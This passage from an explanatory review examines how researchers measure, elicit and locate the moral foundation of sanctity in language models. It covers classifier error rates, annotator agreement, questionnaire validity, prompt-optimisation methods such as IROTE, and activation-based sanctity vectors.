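In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared the two approaches on about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments. Their specialized classifier was DeBERTa, a small language model they trained further for this task. The table shows the share of sanctity texts each program missed and the share of texts without sanctity that it wrongly flagged.

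| Program | Missed, tweets | False alarms, tweets | Missed, Reddit | False alarms, Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, specialized | 26.2% | 13.8% | 13.1% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 9.5% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.4% | 8.0% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.2% | 12.2% | 71.5% | 16.0% |
| o4-mini | 78.2% | 11.5% | 85.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 6.0% |

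All five language models missed most of the sanctity texts. Sonnet 4 missed 64.6% of the sanctity texts from Twitter but 25.4% of the care texts. A more elaborate prompt cut Sonnet 3.7's miss rate on Reddit from 69.5% to 43.0% but tripled its false alarm rate to 20.0%. The same prompt raised Haiku's miss rate to 85.7%.

DeBERTa found far more of the sanctity texts, but it also flagged many texts that had no sanctity label. Only 9.8% of the Reddit comments had the label. In 1,000 comments, DeBERTa would correctly flag about 85 of the 98 with the label and wrongly flag about 264 of the other 902, so about three quarters of its sanctity flags would be mistakes.

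Errors of this size can hide real differences between models. Suppose one model expresses sanctity in 10% of its texts and another in 20%, and a researcher uses Sonnet 4 to count those texts. At its Reddit error rates, Sonnet 4 would flag 8.8% of the first model's texts and 11.2% of the second's. The researcher would see a difference of 2.4 percentage points instead of 10.

In one of Oliver and colleagues' counts, a classifier put few of the chatbots' reasons for condemning sanctity violations in the sanctity category. The other reasons may have been about harm, or the classifier may have missed sanctity when a chatbot expressed it in words the classifier didn't recognize.

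### Do people recognize it any better?

Skórski and Landowska counted a text as being about sanctity if even one human annotator said so. Some of the "missed" texts are therefore ones that most of the annotators would have missed too. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, used a stricter standard, the majority vote, and dropped comments that only one person had labelled. With its better prompt, GPT-4 still found only 49% of the sanctity comments, and only 30% of the comments it flagged were correct. Researchers often combine these two figures, called recall and precision, in a single score:

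F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4's F1 was 0.37 for sanctity and 0.69 for care.

Bulla and colleagues then tested the annotators in the same way, checking each person's labels against the majority vote of the others. On comments about everyday life, annotators averaged an F1 of 0.29 for sanctity and 0.73 for care, while GPT-4 scored 0.39 and 0.83. GPT-4 can do better than a typical annotator because the majority vote is a kind of average, and a program may come closer to it than any one person does. In a comparison with the annotator who was best at sanctity, GPT-4 scored 0.29 and the annotator scored 0.40.

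Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the concept of sanctity or from the word itself. Bulla and colleagues suggest that psychologists may need to reconsider the foundations on which people agree so poorly. Gray and colleagues found that psychologists use "purity" for nine different ideas, so it is unsurprising that annotators disagree about it. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) handles the disagreement by using Bayesian statistics to combine conflicting labels when it evaluates language models.

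Poor agreement also limits how closely any questionnaire could appear to predict sanctity in text. The observed correlation between two measures is approximately

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If the true correlation is 0.6, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.7 and the reliability of the text labels is 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. Measurement error might partly explain Jung and colleagues' result for sanctity in the same way, although GPT-4o had an easier task than the classifiers of tweets because it was given the value each dilemma was about.

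### Valid for people, valid for models

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists tested the validity of the MFQ-30 by giving it to people, and their findings do not automatically carry over to anything else that can produce ratings, such as a language model. A vocabulary test is a fair measure of how much a child has read, because children usually pick up words by reading. But if a child has memorized the answers, a perfect score is little evidence of how much they have read.

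Moral foundations theory holds that, in people, one disposition leads to both a high rating for chastity and a harsh judgement of the man with the frozen chicken. A model, however, might have learned the rating from published questionnaires and the judgement from arguments about disgusting behaviour, and its developer's safety training might have changed one and not the other. The model's ratings would not reveal that the two answers had separate origins, even if the ratings had a high alpha, because a model could answer items consistently just because they appear together in its training data.

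The usual validation methods are also hard to apply. Factor analysis needs a sample of individuals who differ from one another, and Jung and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as such a sample for language models. It could be different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model with many personas, and the result may depend on the choice. They report that other researchers' factor analyses of models' answers to personality tests produced arbitrary factors that did not match those found in people.

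### Is prediction enough?

A researcher could reply that the scores only need to be useful. A person's taste in films might predict how they vote, and a political campaign could use that without believing that taste in films measures political opinions. Similarly, a sanctity score could help someone choose between two models even if neither has anything like a concern with purity. Kirgis calls moral foundations theory "a useful construct" for understanding models' moral biases, and his principal component analysis found orderly differences between companies' models.

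This is a reasonable reply, and it lets researchers avoid arguing about whether a model can care about anything. But it makes the test only as useful as its predictions, and so far those have been poor. Questionnaire scores predict scores on other questionnaires moderately well. They barely predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated the vignettes from one run to the next, and no study has shown that they predict advice about sanctity. Kirgis's results don't supply the missing evidence, because he used the vignettes themselves and did not test whether a questionnaire could predict responses to them.

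Better studies might give stronger evidence that questionnaire answers predict what a model judges and writes. A convincing study would test several dozen unrelated models on many kinds of writing and check whether the sanctity score predicts sanctity in the text better than the care score does. Without that check, a general tendency to be strict could be mistaken for a concern with sanctity, as may have happened with Claude.

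Psychologists rely on questionnaires partly because they cannot follow thousands of people around to see what they do. Researchers can observe a language model's behavior directly by having it write thousands of stories or pieces of advice in a day. Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores did not match how the models in their study behaved, so they recommend tests that resemble the model's real tasks. A questionnaire takes less effort than such tests, but it saves little if the researcher then has to check the score against the model's writing anyway.

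The reply also fails when somebody uses the score as a target. Taste in films may predict votes, but making people watch different films would probably not change their votes. Likewise, a questionnaire score that predicts a model's default behaviour could stop predicting it once a prompt raises the score. This seems to have happened with ICDPO in Bai and colleagues' experiments, where it gave Mistral-7B-Instruct both its highest questionnaire score and its highest violation rate.

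## How well can a prompt make a model express sanctity?

The simplest way to make a model express a value is to prompt it with a persona, such as a set of political views, a religion or a life story. These prompts can change a sanctity score substantially. Religious personas, for instance, scored much higher on sanctity than irreligious ones. It is harder to raise sanctity without changing the rest of the model's outlook, and harder still to make the value show in text that isn't about the model's own opinions.

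### Political identities and one-line beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, that it was politically liberal, moderate or conservative. They then compared its MFQ-30 scores with those of people who described themselves in the same way, adding up the differences over the five foundations:

distance = Σ_f |model_f − people_f|.

| People | From liberals, no prompt | From liberals, liberal prompt | From conservatives, no prompt | From conservatives, conservative prompt |
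| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous online sample | 4.03 | 2.53 | 1.23 | 2.44 |
| American students | 4.83 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.90 |
| Korean students | 3.53 | 1.63 | 2.57 | 2.97 |

The liberal prompt brought the model closer to liberals in all three samples. The conservative prompt took it further from conservatives, partly because it lowered the fairness score, and real conservatives care a good deal about fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. The smaller versions of GPT-3, the later DaVinci3 and Google's PaLM did not adapt to the political prompts as DaVinci2 did.

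Researchers looking for the one-line prompt that would raise sanctity furthest above the other foundations tried "You believe in sanctity", "You believe in purity", "You are religious" and "You stay away from immoral activities". The prompt that worked best was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which they had written for the authority foundation.

The rule for choosing the winning prompt may be part of the explanation. Suppose that "You are religious" raises sanctity, authority and loyalty by one point each. Sanctity's lead over the other two does not grow, so a prompt that raises sanctity alone by half a point would win instead. Even so, a sentence about the importance of people has little to do with purity, and a researcher who saw only the scores could not tell that the prompt was about rank.

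In the donation task, where the model chose among five amounts from $10 to $250, the winning sanctity prompt led to an average donation of $112, compared with $93 when the prompt assigned no belief. Abdulhai and colleagues report spreads of about $15 around both figures, so the effect is not large. The loyalty prompt had a much clearer effect, with an average of $145, but it read "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", and the word "sacrifice" may itself have increased donations, regardless of any change in the loyalty score. These prompts changed both the scores and the donations, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in scores caused the change in donations.

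The result with the conservative prompt is a reason not to read much into the direction of such effects. Given that prompt, the model usually refused to donate anything and gave $24 on average, although research that Abdulhai and colleagues cite found that American conservatives donate more than liberals.

Gabriel Simmons calls this kind of behaviour moral mimicry. His 2022 paper of that name reports that language models tailor their moral rationalizations to a political identity. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) compared human data with models' answers by default, under an explicit ideological prompt, and in the role of a person built from demographic details. Distinguishing the last two is useful because a prompt that says "conservative" encourages the model to act out its idea of a conservative,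 while a persona with, say, an age, a job and a home town leaves the model to infer the politics.

In both cases sanctity comes with other traits. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) notes that earlier work found associations between models' moral and political answers but did not systematically test whether the moral values drive the politics. It therefore conditions models on moral values and measures their resulting political positions. This matters to anyone who wants sanctity alone. For example, a hospice might want its chatbot to speak reverently about the dead without acquiring opinions on immigration.

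### Asking for more sanctity in a text

A prompt can also ask for the value directly, without assigning the model an identity. In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) gave 12 small open models tweets, Reddit posts and news texts to revise, rewrite or continue. One version of the prompt named a moral foundation in the text and asked the model to intensify or diminish it. The models refused only about 3% of these requests.

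A classifier called ME2-BERT gave each text a score from 0 to 1 for each foundation, before and after the change. Greco and colleagues then transformed the scores so that crossing 0.5, the usual threshold for saying that a foundation is present, counts for more than an equal change elsewhere:

φ(s) = s + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))).

The shift is φ of the new score minus φ of the old one. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 gives a shift of 0.61, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 gives 0.43.

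The table shows the shifts when the prompt asked for more sanctity or more care. The last two columns average the published figures for all 12 models.

| Task | Mistral 7B, sanctity | Qwen2.5 7B, sanctity | Llama 3.1 8B, sanctity | All 12, sanctity | All 12, care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revise | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rewrite | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Continue | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

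So the models added sanctity about as easily as care, although psychologists and annotators find sanctity much harder to identify. The moral instruction clearly affected revising and rewriting, because without it those tasks left the overall level of moral language almost unchanged (between −0.03 and 0.05). Continuing a text raised that level by 0.22 to 0.45 even without the instruction, so the bottom row of the table overstates the instruction's effect.

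Removing a value was harder. When the prompt asked for a continuation that made the named foundation less prominent, 10 of the 12 models still raised the average moral score.

Four of the 12 models were "abliterated", meaning their makers had disabled the mechanism that produces refusals. If safety training were suppressing sanctity, these models should have added more of it than the ordinary versions. The abliterated Llama 3.1 did, with a shift of 0.77 when revising, but the abliterated Qwen2.5 shifted by only 0.19, less than the ordinary version.

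These results all depend on ME2-BERT. Greco and colleagues began with 80,700 texts that people had labelled with at least one foundation. They kept the 10,490 on which ME2-BERT's labels matched the human ones exactly, along with an equal number of non-moral texts. This is a sensible way to get reliable starting scores, but it selects texts that suit the classifier, and the rewritten versions went through no such selection. A model could get a high sanctity score from ME2-BERT by scattering words such as "sacred" and "defile" through a news report.

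The size of the shifts is also puzzling. A text that starts at 0.5 or above can gain at most φ(1) − φ(0.5) = 1.50 − 0.75 = 0.75, but Microsoft's Phi-3.5 gained an average of 0.94 when told to continue texts with more sanctity. The averages evidently include texts that started with little sanctity, or changes in other foundations. They are still good evidence that models can follow the instruction, but a poor measure of how much sanctity the models added.

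This experiment also does not test the main use of elicitation. The model had a text and an explicit request to change one aspect of it, whereas someone who wants a chatbot to express reverence needs the value to appear in tasks where nobody asks for it.

### What IROTE looks for

Bai and colleagues designed IROTE to find one short text that works across tasks. They borrow the psychologist Michael Berzonsky's idea that people form their traits by reflecting on experiences relevant to who they are. The text is therefore a first-person reflection, such as "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics", which is meant to evoke the value of security. It goes into the prompt before every task. IROTE does not change the model's parameters or add a steering vector to its internal activations.

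Bai and colleagues define the best reflection, e*, as

e* = argmaxₑ [ TC(e, E) + β Iₑ(v; y | x) ].

Here *v* is the target value, *x* a task, *y* the model's response, and *E* a collection of candidate reflections, e₁ to e_K. The first term stands for compactness and the second for evocativeness. The weight β is 1 in the experiments.

Evocativeness is the mutual information between the value and the response, which is to say how much the response reveals about whether the value is present. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so IROTE maximizes an approximate lower bound:

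(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, e) × log q(v | yᵢⱼ, xᵢ).

The evaluator, *q*, estimates how well a response expresses the value. Suppose it assigns 0.9 to a rating of 5 on a sanctity item and 0.1 to a rating of 2. If reflection A makes the model answer 5 with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise, its score is 0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 0.1 = −0.54. If reflection B makes the two ratings equally likely, its score is −1.20. IROTE ranks A above B because A's score is higher.

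Compactness is a quantity called total correlation. After some approximation it becomes

Σₖ log p(eₖ | e) − log p(E | e),

which is the same as

−Σₖ log [ p(eₖ | e, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) / p(eₖ | e) ].

The second form is easier to interpret. Each fraction compares how well the model predicts a candidate from the reflection and the earlier candidates with how well it does so from the reflection alone. If the fraction is 1, the earlier candidates don't improve the prediction, because the reflection already contains whatever the candidates share.

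Suppose that all the candidates mention respect for holy places, and one also mentions a childhood in Ohio. A reflection can leave out Ohio without lowering its score, but it scores badly if it leaves out holy places, because reading one candidate would then help the model predict the next. A 50-word cap limits the reflection's length, which the formula does not directly penalize.

### How the search runs

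The search starts with ten candidate reflections, which GPT-4o writes from the name of the value. Each reflection is a numbered list of general statements, with an example of behaviour after every statement. IROTE then alternates between its two aims.

In the compactness step, the model generates three samples of the behaviour each candidate implies and drafts shorter versions that capture what the candidates have in common. IROTE keeps the draft with the best compactness score.

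In the evocativeness step, the model answers each questionnaire item six times with that draft in its prompt, and a fixed rule scores how close the ratings are to the end of the scale that fits the value. The model then sees several reflections with their scores, discusses what might improve them, and writes new ones. The reflection with the best evocativeness score goes into the next round. The search ends after five rounds, usually with about three statements left. In a ten-round run with Qwen2.5-7B on all the foundations, the scores rose early and then levelled off.

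Bai and colleagues could not calculate the compactness formula directly for GPT-4o because OpenAI does not disclose the probabilities it requires. Instead, they used the formula as a rationale for asking the model to rate from 0 to 10 how probable one text was given another. They averaged its answers to three differently worded questions, one about probability, one about whether one text supports the other, and one partly about how similar the texts are.

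The choice of tasks matters more. For moral foundations, IROTE optimizes the reflection on the 30 scored items of the MFQ-30. Bai and colleagues then tested the reflection on the MFQ-2 and on MoralPrompt, a set of story openings that lead up to a wrongful act. The MFQ-2 is a fairly easy test of whether the effect carries over to other tasks, because it is another questionnaire on the same subject and both versions ask about chastity in nearly the same words. MoralPrompt is a much better test because it was not used in the optimization and looks nothing like a questionnaire.

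### The sanctity reflection

IROTE produced a 46-word reflection for sanctity with GPT-4o, made up of two statements. In the first, the speaker values purity and sacredness, for example by regularly cleaning their living space "to honor its sanctity" and avoiding heavy drinking. In the second, the speaker embraces reverence, and so behaves respectfully in holy places, avoids offensive language and looks for uplifting entertainment.

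Some of this is close to questionnaire content. The MFQ-30 asks about purity and decency, and the MFQ-2 has an item on foul language, so a reflection that tells the model to avoid offensive language nearly gives it the answer to that item. But the reflection doesn't mention sex, which accounts for half of the MFQ-2 sanctity scale. GPT-4o scored 9.11 out of 10, which it could not have done without extending the idea of purity to virginity and fetishes, though it may have learned that connection from texts about the questionnaires.

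The reflection for Qwen2.5-7B was different. Bai and colleagues describe it as 42 words about purity, unity and reverence for nature. This is closer to the feelings of the climbers who objected to bolts in a mountain than to the other model's version of sanctity, which was a clean flat and sobriety. Psychologists have used the word in at least nine senses, so it isn't surprising that searches starting from it can produce different results. A user who wants a particular kind of sanctity has to read the reflection, because the score doesn't show which kind they have.

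Bai and colleagues illustrate the effect of Qwen's IROTE reflection with a story about a work of art, which Qwen continued from one MoralPrompt opening. With the reflection, Qwen described the work as a divine creation that inspires awe. The other methods did worse. With PICLe, which puts short statements of the value in the prompt, Qwen mixed sanctity with degradation. With EvoPrompt, which develops prompts through an evolutionary procedure, it wrote a flat text that barely mentioned sanctity. With Anthology, which gives the model a whole life story, it wrote an emotional text whose protagonist ends up questioning their faith.

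The method's inventors chose this single example, and the last verdict is debatable. Bai and colleagues count the protagonist's doubt as contradicting sanctity, but someone who agonizes over losing their faith may take the sacred more seriously than someone who admires a painting.

### Scores for sanctity

None of the methods in the full comparison changes the tested model's parameters. One method adds three examples similar to the current task to the prompt. These examples come from answers that GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, gave without elicitation, so there is little reason to expect them to help. Bai and colleagues could not run ICDPO, which selects among several responses, or PICLe on GPT-4o because both methods need token probabilities.

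PICLe picks the statements that become most probable after training a copy of the model on the target value. Many MFQ-30 items begin with "Whether or not someone", so the researchers put "I care about" in front. The resulting statements express an interest in whether someone behaved disgustingly, not a commitment to avoiding disgusting behavior, which may be one reason PICLe did poorly.

The table gives the results for sanctity only. The first figure for each model is the MFQ-2 score out of 10, where higher means closer to the target. The second is the violation rate on MoralPrompt, where lower is better.

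| Method | GPT-4o, MFQ-2 | GPT-4o, violations | Qwen2.5-7B, MFQ-2 | Qwen2.5-7B, violations | Mistral-7B, MFQ-2 | Mistral-7B, violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No elicitation | 5.83 | 68.94% | 7.61 | 65.97% | Uncertain | 74.06% |
| Similar examples | 6.39 | 75.17% | 6.39 | 74.46% | 6.83 | 84.78% |
| ICDPO | Not tested | Not tested | 6.89 | 52.32% | 9.22 | 77.34% |
| PICLe | Not tested | Not tested | 7.83 | 59.70% | 7.22 | 65.56% |
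| Anthology | 9.56 | 69.68% | 8.67 | 49.52% | 8.50 | 53.60% |
| EvoPrompt | 9.22 | 52.76% | 8.33 | 40.36% | 8.22 | 37.60% |
| IROTE | 9.11 | 51.68% | 9.33 | 36.02% | 8.94 | 37.50% |

Mistral's untreated questionnaire score is uncertain because the appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper lists the same five scores for Mistral and Qwen, to the second decimal. This is probably a copying error. Their table for another questionnaire also has identical rows for the two models, and the repeated row matches Qwen's overall average but not Mistral's.

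Two of the violation rates are also mixed up. In the main results, the average rate over all the foundations is 72% for untreated Qwen and 65% for untreated Mistral, but the appendix has them the other way round. The appendix is probably right, because Bai and colleagues report elsewhere that IROTE cut Qwen's rate by 44.86%, to 36.07%, which implies a starting rate of about 65%. If so, ICDPO raised Mistral's average rate from 72% to 74%, a smaller increase than the main results suggest. ICDPO still failed to improve Mistral's writing while giving it nearly perfect questionnaire answers.

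Bai and colleagues don't fully specify how they turn MFQ-2 ratings into scores out of ten, so readers can't convert GPT-4o's 5.83 back to the usual 1-to-5 scale and compare it with the averages for Ireland or Egypt. The problem of fitting the MFQ-2's six scales to five foundations affects the averages across foundations, but not the sanctity scores.

### A life story that changes only the questionnaire

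Anthology on GPT-4o is the clearest case of superficial elicitation in the table. It produced the highest sanctity score of any method with any model, 9.56, but its violation rate was slightly worse than with no elicitation.

To compare the two tests, it helps to express each result as a share of the improvement that was available. If *s₀* and *s₁* are the questionnaire scores before and after elicitation, and *v₀* and *v₁* the violation rates, then

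questionnaire gain = (s₁ − s₀) / (10 − s₀)

writing gain = (v₀ − v₁) / v₀.

| Method | GPT-4o, questionnaire gain | GPT-4o, writing gain | Qwen2.5-7B, questionnaire gain | Qwen2.5-7B, writing gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthology | 89% | −1% | 44% | 25% |
| EvoPrompt | 81% | 23% | 30% | 39% |
| IROTE | 79% | 25% | 72% | 45% |

Anthology's procedure helps explain the high questionnaire score. The model is given questionnaire answers that fit the target value and writes a life story for a person who would have given them. That story goes into the prompt for later tasks. When the model fills in the MFQ-2, it therefore answers as a devout character it invented from answers to a very similar questionnaire.

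MoralPrompt has the model continue a story about somebody other than that character, rather than give the character's opinions. A narrator with strict views on purity can still describe a desecration. Bai and colleagues blame the padding in the life stories, such as ages, home towns and family details, which they think distracts from the value. They also think moral norms are harder to convey through a simplified biography than personal motives are.

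Neither explanation accounts for the other two models. On Qwen and Mistral, life stories cut sanctity violations by 16 and 20 percentage points. Even on GPT-4o, Anthology reduced authority violations from 62% to 51%, but it barely changed care violations. So the same method can be superficial for one model and value but carry over well for another, and a researcher would have to check each combination.

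### How much of the improvement comes from IROTE?

Bai and colleagues conclude that IROTE ranks first or second among the methods for every trait system and model. But it ranks third for sanctity when GPT-4o is tested on the MFQ-2. EvoPrompt also beats IROTE on GPT-4o's average across all the foundations, scoring 9.56 against 9.31 on the MFQ-2 and 45.66% against 47.08% on MoralPrompt, where lower is better. The appendix summary swaps EvoPrompt's GPT-4o figures with Anthology's, so readers who rely on it will miss EvoPrompt's lead.

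For sanctity violations alone, IROTE leads EvoPrompt by 4.3 points on Qwen, 1.1 on GPT-4o and 0.1 on Mistral. The published results don't include error margins, but if completions of the same opening mostly turn out the same way, the standard error of a rate near 50% over MoralPrompt's 506 sanctity openings is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 506) = 2.2 points. The lead on Qwen may therefore be real, but the other two are too small to distinguish from chance.

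Bai and colleagues gave EvoPrompt the same initial reflections, evaluator, format and number of rounds as IROTE, but EvoPrompt lacks IROTE's compactness term and its way of drafting new candidates. EvoPrompt still did nearly as well on two of the three models, so most of the improvement on those two probably comes from what the methods share: a few first-person statements with examples of behaviour, which the model revises based on its questionnaire scores.

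A much simpler prompt might do most of the work as well. When Bai and colleagues varied the length of the reflection for Qwen, ten words were enough to cut violations over all the foundations by 41%, compared with 45% for the standard 50 words. (Reflections of 75 and 100 words did better than either, at about 54%, so brevity isn't always an advantage.)

Their comparison leaves out a plain instruction such as "Write as someone who values purity and reverence," which is the obvious thing for a user to try first. Such instructions were not the most effective prompts on GPT-3, but Greco and colleagues found that newer models readily add sanctity to a text when a prompt asks for it. Nobody can tell how much five rounds of optimization improve on a single sentence until someone tests them against each other.

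### What the reflection leaves undone

Even with IROTE, the classifier labeled just over half of GPT-4o's completions as violating sanctity. The openings are meant to provoke violations, so this doesn't show that the reflection failed. If the classifier is as inaccurate on GPT-4o's text as it was on GPT-4's, and errs equally in both directions, the true rate fell from about 81% to 53%, a bigger improvement than the published figures show. But a reflection can also change how often the classifier errs. If a model writes about awe and the divine, the classifier may be less likely to detect a character's wrongdoing.

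IROTE helped larger models in the Qwen2.5 family more. Across all the foundations, it cut violations by 35% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 45% at 7 billion, 67% at 14 billion and 70% at 32 billion. GPT-4o doesn't fit this trend, since IROTE cut its violations by only 29%. Size alone doesn't determine how much a reflection reduces violations, and results for one company's models are a poor guide to another's.

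The sanctity reflection may also raise other foundations. Bai and colleagues report each reflection's score only on its own target, so a sanctity reflection that also made the model more deferential to authority would score just as well. This is quite possible, since the text includes holy places and offensive language. The rewriting experiments had a similar problem, because intensifying one foundation usually changed the order of the others.

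The scoring also favors extreme answers. A score of 10 means that the model chose the target end of the scale every time, which few people would do. A method that made the model answer like a moderately religious person would therefore rank below one that made it answer like a zealot. The conservative prompt made GPT-3 less like real conservatives, and a search that pushes every rating towards one end could similarly make a model less like real devout people.

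In real conversations, the reflection comes at the start, and its effect may fade as other text follows it. Bai and colleagues tested this by having Qwen answer up to ten unrelated exam questions between the reflection and the questionnaire. IROTE held up better than EvoPrompt and PICLe, although all three fluctuated. They ran the test only with personality traits, so it remains unknown how long a model would keep expressing sanctity.

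They tested no reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and list OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as omissions. Both are now old. A reasoning model might apply the reflection more thoroughly, because it can restate the value before it continues a story. Its reasoning might equally lead it to include a grave robbery because the story is about one.

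## How is sanctity represented inside a model, and can it be steered there?

A prompt changes a model's behaviour by changing its input text. With an open model, whose files anyone can download, researchers can also inspect the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, and change those instead. The model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If the model distinguishes a desecrated grave from a broken promise, its activations for the two must differ in at least one layer.

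In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues looked for such differences in 14 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions. The experiment requires access to a model's activations, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run it on those companies' flagship models.

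### A direction for sanctity

Yu and colleagues started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They compared the sanctity scenes, such as the one in the morgue, with scenes in which somebody merely breaks a social convention. For each scene they recorded the activation *h* at the last token. If A is the set of sanctity scenes and B the set of convention scenes, the sanctity vector at a given layer is

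v = (average h over A − average h over B) / (length of that difference).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the sanctity scenes average (4, 5) and the convention scenes average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the opening words "You see a man".

A stable average needs many scenes, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write more until each category had about 200. The model wrote roughly nine in ten of the final 1,325 scenes, and at most about 130 came from the original set. Experts reviewed the new scenes, and 39 people, mainly PhD students, rated a sample of old and new ones for wrongness. The averages were close, at 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5. But the raters judged only how wrong the acts were, not which foundation they violated. A new sanctity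 scene could get the expected rating because it seemed cruel, and only the expert review guards against that.

The sanctity and convention scenes were similar in length, and a program that scores the emotional tone of words found almost no difference in tone between them. That makes it less likely that the vector simply represents unpleasantness, though a program that scores words one at a time may miss the unpleasantness of a scene described in neutral words such as "man", "frozen chicken" and "kitchen".

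### Testing the direction on Reddit posts

The vector is useful only if it also picks out sanctity in texts that nobody wrote for the purpose. Yu and colleagues therefore took Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral foundations, kept those with one confident label, and had the models read them. The score of a post is the projection of its activation onto the vector:

s = v · h.

In the two-number example, a post about a defiled shrine with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a post about a parking ticket with activation (3, −1) scores 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. If the vector works, posts labelled for sanctity should usually score higher than non-moral posts.

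A standardized Wasserstein distance measures the gap between the two groups' scores. It is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the spread within the groups. The result reported for each model and foundation is from the layer with the largest gap. All 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The largest was for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B.

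These numbers are easier to judge as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sanctity post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. Guessing gives 0.5. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where *d* is the standardized distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.71 gives an AUC of about 0.69, and 0.16 gives about 0.55, which is close to the lowest value that Yu and colleagues report. Someone who sorted equal numbers of posts with a cutoff halfway between the two averages would be right 64% of the time in the best case and 53% in the worst. The weakest results may also owe something to choosing the best of several dozen layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the expected order was reversed at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations.

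The test was hard, however, because the vectors came from one-sentence scenes that were tidier than the posts. Linear classifiers do much better on easier material. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one for each foundation on three base models from the research institute Ai2. The training texts were pairs of moral and neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, every classifier was 100% accurate at one or more layers, although each test set had only eight pairs.

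*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) also decoded the foundations from the activations of several mid-sized models, most accurately in the middle layers. Activations in those layers predicted how wrong people thought the acts were, and their pattern resembled activity in the human posterior cingulate cortex. The most informative layers may differ between models, since in a related measurement by Yu and colleagues, the match with moral concepts peaked in the middle of the Llama models but near the ends of the Qwen models.

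These models encode something about sanctity, and they learn it from predicting text, before they are trained as assistants. This doesn't mean they endorse sanctity, because a model needs to recognize it to write either a sermon or a parody of one.

### Before and after post-training

Post-training affected the vectors differently across model families. In Mistral-7B, it raised the separation of sanctity posts by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the separation of all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation increased most for care, by 0.35, while in the 70-billion-parameter Llama it hardly changed.

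The comparison favours the base models, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer at which the base model separated the posts best and then measured the tuned model at the same layer. Suppose the distances at three layers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 before tuning and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 after. The best value is 0.5 both times, but this method would show a fall of 0.1. The rise in Mistral is therefore more convincing than the falls in Qwen, although in the layer-by-layer results most of the tuned Qwen2.5 models also peak lower than their base versions or at about the same height.

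Post-training had its clearest effect on the direction of the vectors. It reduced the share of layers with the order reversed from 33% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version.

None of this settles whether models score low on sanctity because of their training text or because of post-training. Post-training could make a model both better at recognizing sanctity and less willing to agree that chastity is a virtue.

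### Which foundations lie near sanctity?

In most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, sanctity was far from the other two binding foundations, loyalty and authority. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the standardized distance between sanctity and authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Care was also fairly isolated, while fairness was close to loyalty and authority. The tuned Qwen3 model was an exception, with sanctity only 0.19 from care.

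Reblitz-Richardson also found sanctity and care in the same cluster, at 10 of the 16 layers of the smallest model, and suggests that both concern protection, care of people and sanctity of sacred things. The pairing is weak. At the layer shown in most detail, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.23, slightly below the average of 0.26 for all pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The test found no sign that the models divide the foundations into individualizing and binding groups, but it could hardly have detected such a division, because six foundations, including liberty, can form two groups of three in only ten ways, which made the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

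Karami and colleagues, by contrast, report a hierarchy that fits the theory. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) argues, based on 23 models, that language models compress distinct moral concepts together. These studies used different models, texts and measures, which is a reason not to rely on any one map.

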